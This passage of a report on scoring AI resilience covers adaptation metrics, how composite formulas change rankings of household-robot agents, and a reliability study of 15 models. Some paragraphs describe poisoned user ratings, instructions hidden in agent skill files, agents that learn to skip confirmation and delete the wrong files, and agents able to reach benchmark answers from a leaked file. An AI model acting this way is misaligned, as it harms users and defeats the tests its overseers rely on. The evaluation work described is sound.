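| Forward transfer | Performance on an unlearned task after learning another, divided by performance before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Performance on a known task after learning another, divided by performance before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Performance compared with a system trained only on that task | 1 |
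| Sample efficiency | Performance gained from experience, compared with the same single-task system | 1 |

A neutral value makes it easier to tell improvement from harm, but its meaning depends on the measure. For the first three measures, it means that performance didn't change, while for the last two it means that the system matched a specialist. One system that learned to find objects in simulated homes averaged 3.11 for forward transfer and 1.11 for backward transfer, so it improved on its own past performance. Its relative performance was 0.88, so it was still worse than separate specialists.

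Ratios also exaggerate gains from a low starting point. A rise from 0.02 to 0.10 gives a forward transfer of 5, but an equal rise from 0.50 to 0.58 gives 1.16. Forward transfer also depends on the choice of tasks. In StarCraft, four of the six tasks and variants involved similar combat, so the researchers expected high forward transfer even from a system that wasn't built for lifelong learning.

Baker and colleagues kept the five measures separate because they found early on that one metric would not be enough, and they wanted to understand the systems' strengths and weaknesses instead of naming the best one. A combined score could have hidden the differences between two systems for recognising household objects. The first had a performance maintenance of −0.44 and a sample efficiency of 1.61. The second learned faster, with a sample efficiency of 3.40, but its performance maintenance was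 −20.81. The developers continued with the first because it was more stable.

An average of the four ratios would have favoured the second system, by 1.92 to 1.39. Adding performance maintenance to the average would have favoured the first system, by 1.02 to −2.62, mostly because that measure is a difference in the original units and can be much larger than the ratios.

It can be hard to improve all the measures at once. In a driving experiment, researchers cut the strength of one mechanism for protecting old knowledge to a tenth of its usual level. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, and performance maintenance seemed to improve from −2.73 to 0.26, though the evidence for the second change was weaker (p = 0.055). Sample efficiency, however, fell from 7.07 to 3.23. The researchers had predicted that less protection would reduce forgetting, because the tasks came in short, repeated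 blocks and strong protection could preserve a half-learned version of each task that interfered with later learning.

Alongside their adaptation measures, Baker and colleagues tried to measure whether a system recovers after a drop in performance. They report that the attempt failed, even though the programme was large and had its own evaluation team.

### Models that update themselves in use

Test-time adaptation is riskier than continual learning because the model adapts without access to the correct answers. One common approach adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. This can help with problems such as a dirty camera lens, but it may also make the model more confident in its mistakes. Each update starts from the parameters produced by the last, so these errors can build up.

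In 2023, Press, Schneider and colleagues tested a simple alternative called RDumb, which periodically resets the model to its original state. It did better than many methods designed to adapt continually. A reset discards everything the model has learned in use, so in the methods that did worse than RDumb, the changes that built up over time hurt performance more than they helped.

Short tests can miss losses that appear later as a model adapts. Suppose a frozen model has an accuracy of 0.60 under a lasting disturbance, while an adapting version scores 0.70 on the first 2,000 inputs and 0.50 on the next 8,000. A test that stopped after 2,000 inputs would show a gain of 0.10, but the full test would show an average loss of 0.06. If resetting the adapting model every 2,000 inputs kept its accuracy at 0.70, it would beat both other versions, although none of its changes would last. The reset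 model would therefore rank first on a score that measured performance in use, but would get no credit on one that counted only lasting change.

### Examples, memory and experience

The adaptability delta appears to be a ready-made adaptation score for language-model agents. In *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, AlShikh and colleagues define it as few-shot performance minus zero-shot performance. The test compares an agent's success rate on 50 tasks in a new field without examples with its success rate when it has three to five examples. An agent that improves from 60 to 85 per cent has a delta of 25 percentage points.

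The delta measures how well the agent uses examples that someone else has chosen. The agent doesn't have to gather experience, decide what to keep or remember it later. Removing the examples from the agent's instructions should make the gain disappear, because nothing else about the deployed agent has changed. AlShikh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework evaluates agents at a single point in time, and call for studies that follow agents for longer.

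The delta also penalises agents that start well. In the paper's simulated data, the hybrid agent rises from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00 in marketing, a delta of 0.21. A simpler agent rises from 0.70 to 0.92, a delta of 0.22, so it counts as more adaptable although it scored lower both before and after. In three other fields, where the hybrid had more room to improve, its delta was 0.27. The paper also gives 0.27 as the hybrid's average, but the five figures in its table average 0.25.

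*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) came closer to measuring learning from experience. Its agents had repeated trials at unfamiliar tasks in a simulated world. The first trial measured how well an agent handled a new task, and the improvement over later trials measured how much it learned from its own attempts. To test whether that learning lasts, the tester would also have to retest the agent after it had done other tasks.

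*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) uses the word "adaptation" in yet another sense, for the drop in agents' success rate when computer-terminal tasks are altered so that the usual approach may no longer work. On pairs of tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 88.8 per cent on the original versions to 79.7 per cent on the altered ones, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 75.9 to 46.6 per cent. An agent has to change its plan to succeed, but the test doesn't check whether it would do better next time, so in a composite score the drop belongs under resistance.

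A tester can measure what a memory contributes by running the same agent with and without it. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison, in which only the tool changes, for tools that improve while the agent stays frozen. It notes that few benchmarks yet repeat the comparison across different agents.

In the 2025 orchard experiment, the scenarios became harsher as the agents' lessons accumulated, so falling scores don't show that the lessons were useless. Comparing the agents with a second group that started each scenario with an empty memory would have shown how much the lessons helped.

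### When adaptation does harm

Forgetting is the easiest harm to detect, because the tester can rerun old tasks. Learning from poisoned feedback can be harder to spot. Suppose an agent saves the procedures that users rate highly, and an attacker gives top ratings to answers that recommend a fraudulent website. The agent's average rating will rise as it learns to recommend the site. A tester who used the same ratings to measure adaptation would record an improvement, so the test needs tasks and judgements that the attacker can't influence.

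Saved procedures can also come from outside the agent. The *Adaptation of Agentic AI* survey describes Skill-Inject, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the skill files that agents load to learn new procedures. An agent that readily picks up new skills might score well on a measure of adaptation but badly on Skill-Inject.

Adaptation can make a system less safe even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that became less safe as they improved themselves, for example as they accumulated memories. An agent might learn that it finishes more tasks when it doesn't ask for confirmation, and then delete the wrong files. If the adaptation measure counts only completed tasks, skipping confirmation will look like progress until the deletions cause tasks to fail. The tester therefore has to repeat both the safety tests and the tests of ordinary work after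 the agent has learned.

### The sign and the reference point

An adaptation measure needs to allow negative scores, and zero should mean that the changed system does exactly as well as an unchanged copy under the same conditions. The tester should save that copy and run it at the same time as the changed system, because easier conditions can look like learning when the changed system is compared with old results.

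Moskalenko and colleagues describe adaptation as changing to cope better with future threats, so testing C's retraining requires a second disturbance. Suppose the retrained C falls only to 0.85 in the second disturbance, after falling to 0.70 in the first. If a copy of C saved before retraining falls to 0.70 again, the gain from retraining is 0.15. If the copy falls only to 0.83, the second disturbance was milder than the first and the gain is 0.02.

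Researchers can also compare the system with a specialist or a jointly trained model to see how much it could have learned, and with a periodically reset version of itself to see whether its accumulated changes are worth keeping. But a system that does worse than a specialist can still have benefited from adapting.

Whether an adaptation is good or bad can also depend on which conditions the system will meet. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 0.15 on new conditions and lowers it by 0.20 on old ones. Average accuracy rises by 0.045 if the old conditions make up 30 per cent of future use, but falls by 0.06 if they make up 60 per cent. The tester therefore has to estimate that share, which will differ between buyers, before judging the adaptation.

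A scale from 0 to 10, like the one for the Cloud Security Alliance's plasticity pillar, has no natural way to record harmful change. The composite score could instead include a term that adds points for useful change and subtracts them for harmful change. The tester must then measure resistance on the version from before the update, or the same improvement will count twice.

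## How far does the ranking depend on the formula?

The way a tester combines separate measurements of the parts of resilience into one score can determine which system ranks first. In one set of published results for ten household-robot agents, any of three agents can rank first, depending only on how the tester puts the parts on a common scale.

The standard guide to this kind of arithmetic is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries on matters such as competitiveness. It sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. The ranking depends most directly on these steps:

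- Normalisation puts measures with different units on a common scale.
- Weighting sets how much each measure counts.
- Aggregation combines the measures, and the formula determines how much compensation it allows between a strong part and a weak one.
- Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices to see whether the ranking holds.

### Ten household-robot agents

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) provides results well suited to trying this out. The researchers tested ten ways of controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks of finding, handling and carrying objects. They disturbed the surroundings, the objects and the wording of the instructions, and measured three things.

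- Recovery cost is the extra work an agent does between leaving its normal course and returning to an acceptable one, relative to the work it had left. It includes extra planning, extra movement, lost progress and added risk.
- Instability is how much an agent's behaviour fluctuates when the instructions or conditions change slightly. The researchers call this measure "policy stability", although lower values are better.
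- Stress capacity is the highest severity of disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still meets a set of minimum requirements.

The first measures recovery, and the other two mostly concern resistance. The researchers left out long-term adaptation because it is harder to observe during an agent's task, so adding the three together would still not cover all of resilience.

| Agent | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) | Tasks completed successfully (%) |
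|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5 |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3 |
| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 22.2 |
| CLARE | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 | 28.4 |
| SayCan | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 57.0 |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8 |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5 |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8 |
| SMART-LLM | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 | 55.7 |
| "Baseline" | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 53.0 |

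No agent is best on all three measures. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost, InnerMono is the most stable, and CoPAL has the highest stress capacity. The success rate does not show these differences. Reflexion and CoPAL complete about the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high. ReAct completes few tasks, and its low recovery cost may be partly misleading because the published procedure leaves out failures with no recovery, as the power-grid restoration times do.

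The researchers then modified an agent to improve one property at a time. To reduce recovery cost, they gave its planner hints after failures such as repeated tool errors. To improve stability, they gave it a running record of finished and pending subtasks. To improve graceful extensibility, they added a monitor that detected when the agent was waiting without making progress and prompted it to act or stop.

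| Tuned for | Recovery cost | Instability | Task completion, extensibility measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 59.11 → 33.73 | 0.6834 → 0.6870 | 0.887 → 0.819 |
| Stability | 51.01 → 43.01 | 0.6788 → 0.6772 | 0.903 → 0.750 |
| Graceful extensibility | 36.70 → 99.59 | 0.6917 → 0.6371 | 0.833 → 0.917 |

Each modification made at least one other property worse. The clearest case is the last, which raised completion by 10 per cent but also raised recovery cost by 171 per cent. The stability modification hardly affected overall instability, although a separate step-by-step measure fell by 20 per cent. The results have no error ranges, so the smallest changes may be noise. The researchers conclude that buyers should match an agent to the failures they expect, and that resilience is a "multi-dimensional execution profile rather than a single scalar ranking".

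### The choice of scale

The study gives no total. The totals below are new arithmetic on its published averages, starting with min-max scaling, a common method of normalisation:

scaled score = (result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result)

The best agent on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Baseline's recovery score is (25.0 − 57.3) ÷ (6.5 − 57.3) = 0.636. It gets 0.797 for stability and 0.906 for stress capacity, so its average is 0.780. CoPAL gets 0.894, 0.390 and 1, which average 0.761, so Baseline leads.

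Other common scales give a different order, even though all three parts still have equal weights.

| Scale | Baseline | CoPAL | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.698 |
| Min-max, with the logarithm of recovery cost | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.698 |
| Ratio to the best agent | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.737 |
| Standard deviations from the average agent | 0.781 | 0.696 | 0.514 |

Taking logarithms gives equal percentage changes equal weight, so a fall in recovery cost from 50 to 25 counts as much as one from 12 to 6. The OECD handbook's worked example, a United Nations index of countries' technology, uses logarithms for telephones and electricity because they matter most at early stages of development. On the ratio scale, ReAct scores 1 for recovery and Baseline scores 0.26, because ReAct's recovery cost is about a quarter of Baseline's.

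Whether a logarithm is appropriate depends on how the extra work affects the owner, which the robot experiments can't show. If every unit of extra work uses the same amount of electricity and staff time, the plain scale is better. If the owner hardly notices the difference between 40 and 50 units but does notice the difference between 5 and 15, the logarithm is more accurate.

### Equal weights are also a choice

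Doubling the weight on recovery cost puts CoPAL first with 0.794 on the min-max scale. ReAct follows with 0.774, and Baseline drops to third with 0.744. Equal weighting gives recovery 33 per cent of the total weight. If the other two parts keep equal weights, Baseline leads while recovery has less than 38 per cent, CoPAL leads from there up to 58 per cent, and ReAct leads above that. Raising recovery's weight by five percentage points is therefore enough to change the leader.

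Even equal weights set an exchange rate between the measures. The ten agents' recovery costs span 50.8 and their instability spans 0.251. With min-max scaling and equal weights, reducing instability by 0.01 improves the score as much as reducing recovery cost by about 2.0. Nobody chose this rate; it depends on which agents were in the test.

The parts also overlap, because the requirements behind stress capacity include recovery cost, along with task progress, completed subgoals, safety violations and instability. An agent with a high recovery cost can therefore lose points under recovery cost and again under stress capacity, so the actual weight on recovery may be more than a third. The OECD advises builders of composites to check for correlated measures and decide whether to correct for them.

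### How much a strong part can compensate for a weak one

Four common formulas for combining scaled scores a, b and c are:

arithmetic mean = (a + b + c) ÷ 3

geometric mean = ∛(a × b × c)

harmonic mean = 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

minimum = the lowest of a, b and c

The formulas differ in how far a gain on one part can offset a loss on another. Suppose a system scores 0.8 on one part and 0.4 on another, and the lower score then falls slightly. To keep the composite score the same, the higher score must rise by an equal amount under the arithmetic mean, about twice that amount under the geometric mean, and about four times that amount under the harmonic mean. If the composite is the minimum of the two scores, no rise in the higher score can offset the loss.

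| Formula | Gain needed on the stronger part | Baseline | CoPAL | ReAct | InnerMono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Equal to the loss | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.698 | 0.591 |
| Geometric mean | 2 times the loss | 0.771 | 0.704 | 0.662 | 0.514 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 times the loss | 0.763 | 0.641 | 0.629 | 0.449 |
| Minimum | No gain is enough | 0.636 | 0.390 | 0.453 | 0.272 |

Baseline leads under all four formulas because it has no very low score, and its lead grows as the formula lets high scores offset low ones less. CoPAL's instability lowers its composite score, and it falls behind ReAct when only the lowest score counts. For these agents, the choice of mean affects first place less than the choice of scale or weights does.

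The stricter formulas fit badly with min-max scaling, which always gives the worst system on each measure a 0. Reflexion, CycleVLA and AgentEvolver are each the worst on one measure, so their geometric means are 0 however well they do on the other two. If Reflexion were removed from the comparison, InnerMono would have the highest recovery cost, and its geometric mean would fall from 0.514 to 0 even though its own results had not changed.

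Some formulas fall between the arithmetic mean and the minimum. To calculate stress capacity, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* compares an agent's results with five thresholds and averages only the weakest few. The researchers avoided the minimum because they found it too rigid.

### Error ranges

Baseline's lead of 0.018 is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The published results are 25.0 ± 2.03, 0.200 ± 0.009 and 0.79 ± 0.042 for Baseline, and 11.9 ± 1.02, 0.302 ± 0.017 and 0.85 ± 0.078 for CoPAL. The study does not define the ± ranges, which could be standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals.

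If the ranges are standard errors, if the errors are independent, and if the ends of the scale stay fixed, the lead is 0.018 ± 0.055, and CoPAL's lead with a double weight on recovery is 0.051 ± 0.045. Neither lead is strong evidence that the same agent would come first in a repeat of the test. If the ranges are instead standard deviations across tasks, the averages are much more certain than this calculation suggests.

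The separate measures show differences between CoPAL and Baseline that total scores of about 0.77 each would hide. CoPAL's recovery cost is less than half of Baseline's, and its instability is about 50 per cent higher. Both differences are far larger than the stated ranges.

The choice of tasks may add more uncertainty than the ranges suggest. In the tuning experiments, the unmodified agent had recovery costs between 36.70 and 59.11 and instability of about 0.68. In the main comparison, an agent with the same label, "Baseline", had a recovery cost of 25.0 and instability of 0.200. If they were the same agent, its tuning results could not have been predicted from the main comparison, probably because the tuning experiments used different tasks.

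### Removing a third agent

Removing Reflexion from the comparison also changes the leader, even though Baseline beats Reflexion on all three measures. With min-max scaling and equal weights, CoPAL then leads Baseline by 0.748 to 0.734.

Reflexion matters because it has the highest recovery cost, which sets the bottom of the recovery scale. Without it, the highest cost is InnerMono's 43.5, and the range shrinks from 50.8 to 37.0. CoPAL's recovery cost is 13.1 lower than Baseline's. That difference is 0.258 on the recovery scale with Reflexion included and 0.354 without it, while the other two scales stay the same. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks", as Reflexion's does here.

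This reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in 1950. It requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters compare those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy both this condition and a few other reasonable ones. Those are that the rule must accept every possible combination of rankings, always produce a consistent order, rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and not let any single voter always decide the outcome.

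Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied Arrow's theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They point out that it covers only benchmarks that combine rankings, not those that average scores. The theorem therefore does not make the household-robot reversal unavoidable. The reversal comes from min-max scaling, which calculates each agent's score partly from other agents' results. If the tester fixed the ends of each scale in advance, removing Reflexion could not change any other agent's average.

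Replacing scores with ranks does not solve the problem. Baseline's average rank across the three measures is 3.00 and CoPAL's is 3.33. Without Reflexion, which is slightly more stable than CoPAL, the two tie at 3.00. Without SayCan as well, CoPAL leads with 2.67. Baseline's average stays at 3.00 because it beats both removed agents on every measure.

Zhang and Hardt construct a similar example with win rates, which measure how often a model beats other models. Two of three models are tied at 10/27 over nine tasks. They then add a fourth model that ranks below the second model on every task but above the first on three. The second model now leads the first by 19/36 to 16/36 (the paper prints 17/36, which doesn't affect the order), although neither model's task results have changed.

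Adding one model can reverse the order of two others in rankings of real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, response time and output length on the 57 subjects of a knowledge test, and found such a reversal in 44 of them. In world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten.

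### Majority votes and parts that disagree

A majority vote between each pair of agents satisfies independence, because it ignores the other agents, but it can produce a cycle. CoPAL beats Baseline on recovery cost and stress capacity, Baseline beats ReAct on stability and stress capacity, and ReAct beats CoPAL on recovery cost and stability. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures, and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

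Cycles disappear when the measures have enough in common. For example, an odd number of measures produces no cycles if the models can be arranged along a line, such as by size, so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall steadily on either side of it. In tests on small groups of models, majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 99.94 per cent of cases with two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, and in 80.84 per cent with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Resistance, recovery and adaptation are probably closer to the second case, since they are supposed to measure different things.

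When there is no consistent ranking and no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist left out at least one model. For the household robots, however, the shortlist contains all ten agents. Even Reflexion is included, because it beats SMART-LLM, which beats CycleVLA, which beats InnerMono, which beats ReAct, which beats CoPAL.

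A composite ranking tends to be less stable when its components rank systems more differently. Zhang and Hardt compared 18 benchmarks and found that those whose tasks ranked models most differently were the easiest to disrupt. For benchmarks based on win rates, they started with the top fifth of models and looked for weaker ones to add. In more than half of these benchmarks, the additions could move a top model by at least half the length of the ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, they mixed random labels into some tasks. This leaves the order within each task unchanged but narrows the gaps between models, so it works like lowering the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt were searching for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary leaderboard update would usually change the ranking less.

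On a scale of disagreement where 0 means identical rankings, the three household-robot measures score 0.71. Three random rankings would average about 0.67, so these measures agree no better than chance, though ten agents are too few to show that the properties are unrelated in general. If the measures agreed closely, one of them would be nearly enough on its own. Disagreement this large gives more reason to measure all three, but it also makes the composite score depend heavily on the formula.

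### Alternatives to a single ranking

Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents agents from affecting one another's scores, but the ranking still depends on the limits chosen. If the scales run from worst to best as 60 to 0 for recovery cost, 0.5 to 0 for instability and 0 to 1 for stress capacity, CoPAL leads Baseline by 0.683 to 0.658. If the worst recovery cost is set at 100 instead of 60, Baseline leads by 0.713 to 0.709. The limits therefore need a justification, such as the point at which a robot becomes too expensive to run.

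A tester can also set a minimum level for each part, which suits properties such as safety that a buyer wouldn't want to give up for better results elsewhere. Suppose a buyer requires a recovery cost of at most 30, instability of at most 0.30 and a stress capacity of at least 0.50. Only Baseline and ReAct pass. CoPAL exceeds the instability limit by 0.002, far less than its stated error range of 0.017, and ReAct's stress capacity is exactly at the minimum. Minimum levels stop a strong result on one part from making up for a weak one on another, but they also let tiny differences decide which systems pass, so a sensible rule would allow for measurement error or retest borderline cases.

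Agents can also be compared without weights by checking for dominance. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This rules out six of the ten agents, so a buyer who can't choose weights has only ReAct, InnerMono, CoPAL and Baseline to consider. However, Baseline dominates SayCan partly because of a 0.01 lead in stress capacity, which is well within the error ranges. Dominance also becomes rarer as more measures are added. If success rate were a fourth measure, SayCan would return to the list because its success rate is the highest.

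Another option is to try every possible set of weights and report how often each agent leads. With the original min-max scores, CoPAL leads for about 36 per cent of the weightings, Baseline for 31 per cent, ReAct for 22 per cent and InnerMono for 12 per cent. The other six never lead. Baseline leads when the weights are equal. These percentages aren't the chances that each agent is best, since real buyers don't choose weights at random. A narrower range of weights is more useful. If a buyer is sure that each part deserves between a quarter and a half of the weight, only CoPAL and Baseline can lead.

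The household-robot researchers prefer a profile. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) takes a similar approach to software companies, not AI systems, and rates the pressure they face from AI separately from their ability to respond. It combines measures within each dimension, using a rule designed to keep a critically low score visible, but doesn't combine the two dimensions into an overall grade. It also reports how good the evidence for each rating is. The Cloud Security Alliance's 16:5-8-3 notation is a compromise that shows both the total and the three scores that add up to it.

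### The case for a total

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary number can be meaningful and attract attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate measures because they consider the weights arbitrary. According to the handbook, a composite is easier to interpret than many separate figures and makes progress easier to follow over time, but it can hide serious failings, and people may choose the weights to support a conclusion they already want.

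Leaving out the total doesn't remove the weights, though the non-aggregators are right that they are often arbitrary. A buyer can install only one agent in a given robot, so they still have to weigh the parts against each other. Choosing ReAct over Baseline from the profiles means deciding that a recovery cost lower by 18.5 is worth 0.039 more instability and 0.29 less stress capacity. If the buyer writes the weights down, colleagues can question them, apply them to the next purchase, and notice if they change from one meeting to the next.

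This supports letting buyers calculate their own totals more than it supports publishing one. A hospital whose robots must not behave erratically and a warehouse that mainly wants to avoid wasted time should weight the same ten profiles differently, so a single official ranking would be wrong for at least one of them. A publisher could provide the separate results with error ranges, suggest fixed scales, and let each buyer set the weights. If the publisher also wants to name a winner, it can report the range of weights for which that agent stays first. For Baseline with min-max scaling, that range would end when recovery got 38 per cent of the weight and the other two parts shared the rest equally.

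## What would the combined number measure?

A tester can use weights to combine any measurements into a total, even a meaningless one, such as a robot's age plus its number of wheels. A resilience score also needs construct validity, meaning that evidence supports reading it as a measure of resilience. There are three ways to read such a score.

- It could measure one underlying trait, so that a system with more of it resists, recovers and adapts better.
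- It could measure the average service that a system delivers under a stated set of disturbances.
- It could be an index, whose meaning comes from weights that somebody chose for a particular decision.

If the score measures a trait, it is a *reflective* measure, meaning that the trait causes all the results. For example, pupils who are better at arithmetic tend to do better on all ten of a teacher's arithmetic tests, so the teacher could drop one test and still measure the same skill. A cost-of-living index is *formative*, meaning that its parts make it up. The index is still valid if rent rises while fuel gets cheaper, but dropping rent would change what it measures.

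If resistance, recovery and adaptation all reflect one underlying trait, the weights in the combined score hardly matter, and a tester could estimate a missing recovery score from the other two. If they don't, the combined score is only an index whose meaning depends on the weights, and the other two scores can't replace a missing one. Testers can check for a single trait without deployment data by seeing whether the three scores rise and fall together across systems and disturbances.

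### The Princeton reliability study

Reliability is closely related to resilience, and it has a composite score with published results for many agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

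| Dimension | Metrics | Contribution to the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources | Average of outcome, actions and resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, with changed data formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy and capped at 1 | Average of the three |
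| Predictability | Calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate), discrimination (whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures), and the Brier score, which depends on both | Brier score only |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | None |

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

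Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions, with the model's randomness setting at zero where it had one. In other runs the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for broken rules. The main formulas are:

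outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

predictability = 1 − average over tasks of (c − y)²

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, c is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or fails all five, gets an outcome consistency of 1 for that task. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

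These details have already changed the results once. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, readers spotted a statistical error in the preprint. It gave a score of 0 to every task on which an agent was not perfectly consistent, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The researchers also blocked three ways for agents to get the GAIA answers, including a file that contained the correct answer next to the question.

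Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. They leave safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would get 0.99 even on their separate safety score, so a buyer would also need to look at the severity figure.

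Leaving safety out of the total can also hide frequent rule-breaking. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that older model an overall reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench, although it broke at least one rule in 64 per cent of tasks. Adding its safety score of 0.55 as a fourth equal part would lower the total only to 0.66. A buyer could not tell from either total that the model broke rules so often, which supports the researchers' advice to treat safety as a separate hard limit.

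### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that agents became much more accurate over 24 months but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some became much less accurate when the instructions were merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run.

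It is hard to say how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the two are on different scales. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy runs from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An extra 10 points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 more reliability. But the lowest reliability score leaves just 0.31 to gain. The highest reliability score is 58 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the maximum of 1, while the highest accuracy is 76 per cent of the way from 16.7 to 100. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by much less.

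*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their preprint on 14 models, gives several reasons why they could be wrong. They admit that the choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they settled the list before running any experiments. They also note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9.

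The study is an incomplete test of resilience. Its robustness part measures resistance, and an agent that retries a failed tool gets some credit for recovering within a task. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude repair time, which they consider a property of the surrounding infrastructure, and they don't measure adaptation or include attacks. Still, their results can show how three plausible parts of a composite behave across real agents.

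### Do the parts go together?

The correlations below were calculated for this report from the rounded figures in the tracker. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise together in an exact straight line across the agents, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.54 | | |
| Predictability | 0.93 | 0.42 | |
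| Robustness | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | | |

The three parts correlate weakly with one another, at 0.17 to 0.42, which is poor support for a single trait but doesn't rule one out. With only 15 agents, chance could produce correlations of this size, and a true correlation above 0.7 between consistency and predictability would also fit the data. Most agents score close to the maximum for coping with tool failures, which leaves little variation for any other measure to correlate with. Princeton also reports that the same agent's part scores differ substantially between the two benchmarks, which would be unexpected if they reflected a general trait.

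*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* reports a trade-off between resilience properties in the household robots. A trade-off is stronger evidence than a weak correlation against the idea that the combined score measures a single trait, because improving one property would tend to lower another.

Ecologists have studied this question for longer, under the name "dimensionality of stability", which is roughly how many separate numbers it takes to describe how an ecosystem responds to disturbance. If resistance, recovery and the other components always moved together, one number would be enough. In *On the dimensionality of ecological stability*, Donohue, Petchey and colleagues (2013) measured several components in a field experiment on a rocky shore, where they removed some of the animals that feed on other species. The components overlapped a good deal, so stability had far fewer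 dimensions than if they had been unrelated. But strong disturbances changed the relationships between components, and in some cases eliminated them.

A correlation between resistance and recovery that holds in mild conditions may fail in severe ones, which are the conditions a resilience score is meant for. An AI tester who finds that resistance predicts recovery from small faults cannot assume that it also predicts recovery from a large attack.

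Radchuk, De Laender and colleagues (2019), in *The dimensionality of stability depends on disturbance type*, used computer models of five natural communities. They applied random, species-specific and place-specific disturbances, each at four intensities. The type of disturbance affected how strongly the components of stability were correlated in single populations, but not in whole communities. Intensity had no such effect, which seems to conflict with the result from the rocky shore. Dimensionality also varied greatly between species and communities, and Radchuk and colleagues advise against reducing stability to one metric.

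An AI system might have a simpler structure than an ecosystem. A single cause, such as the quality of the underlying model, could in principle drive resistance, recovery and adaptation. But nobody can assume that it does, and the test has to include several kinds of disturbance at several strengths, because an average over many disturbances could show a correlation that doesn't hold for the one a buyer cares about.

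### Would the score restate general capability?

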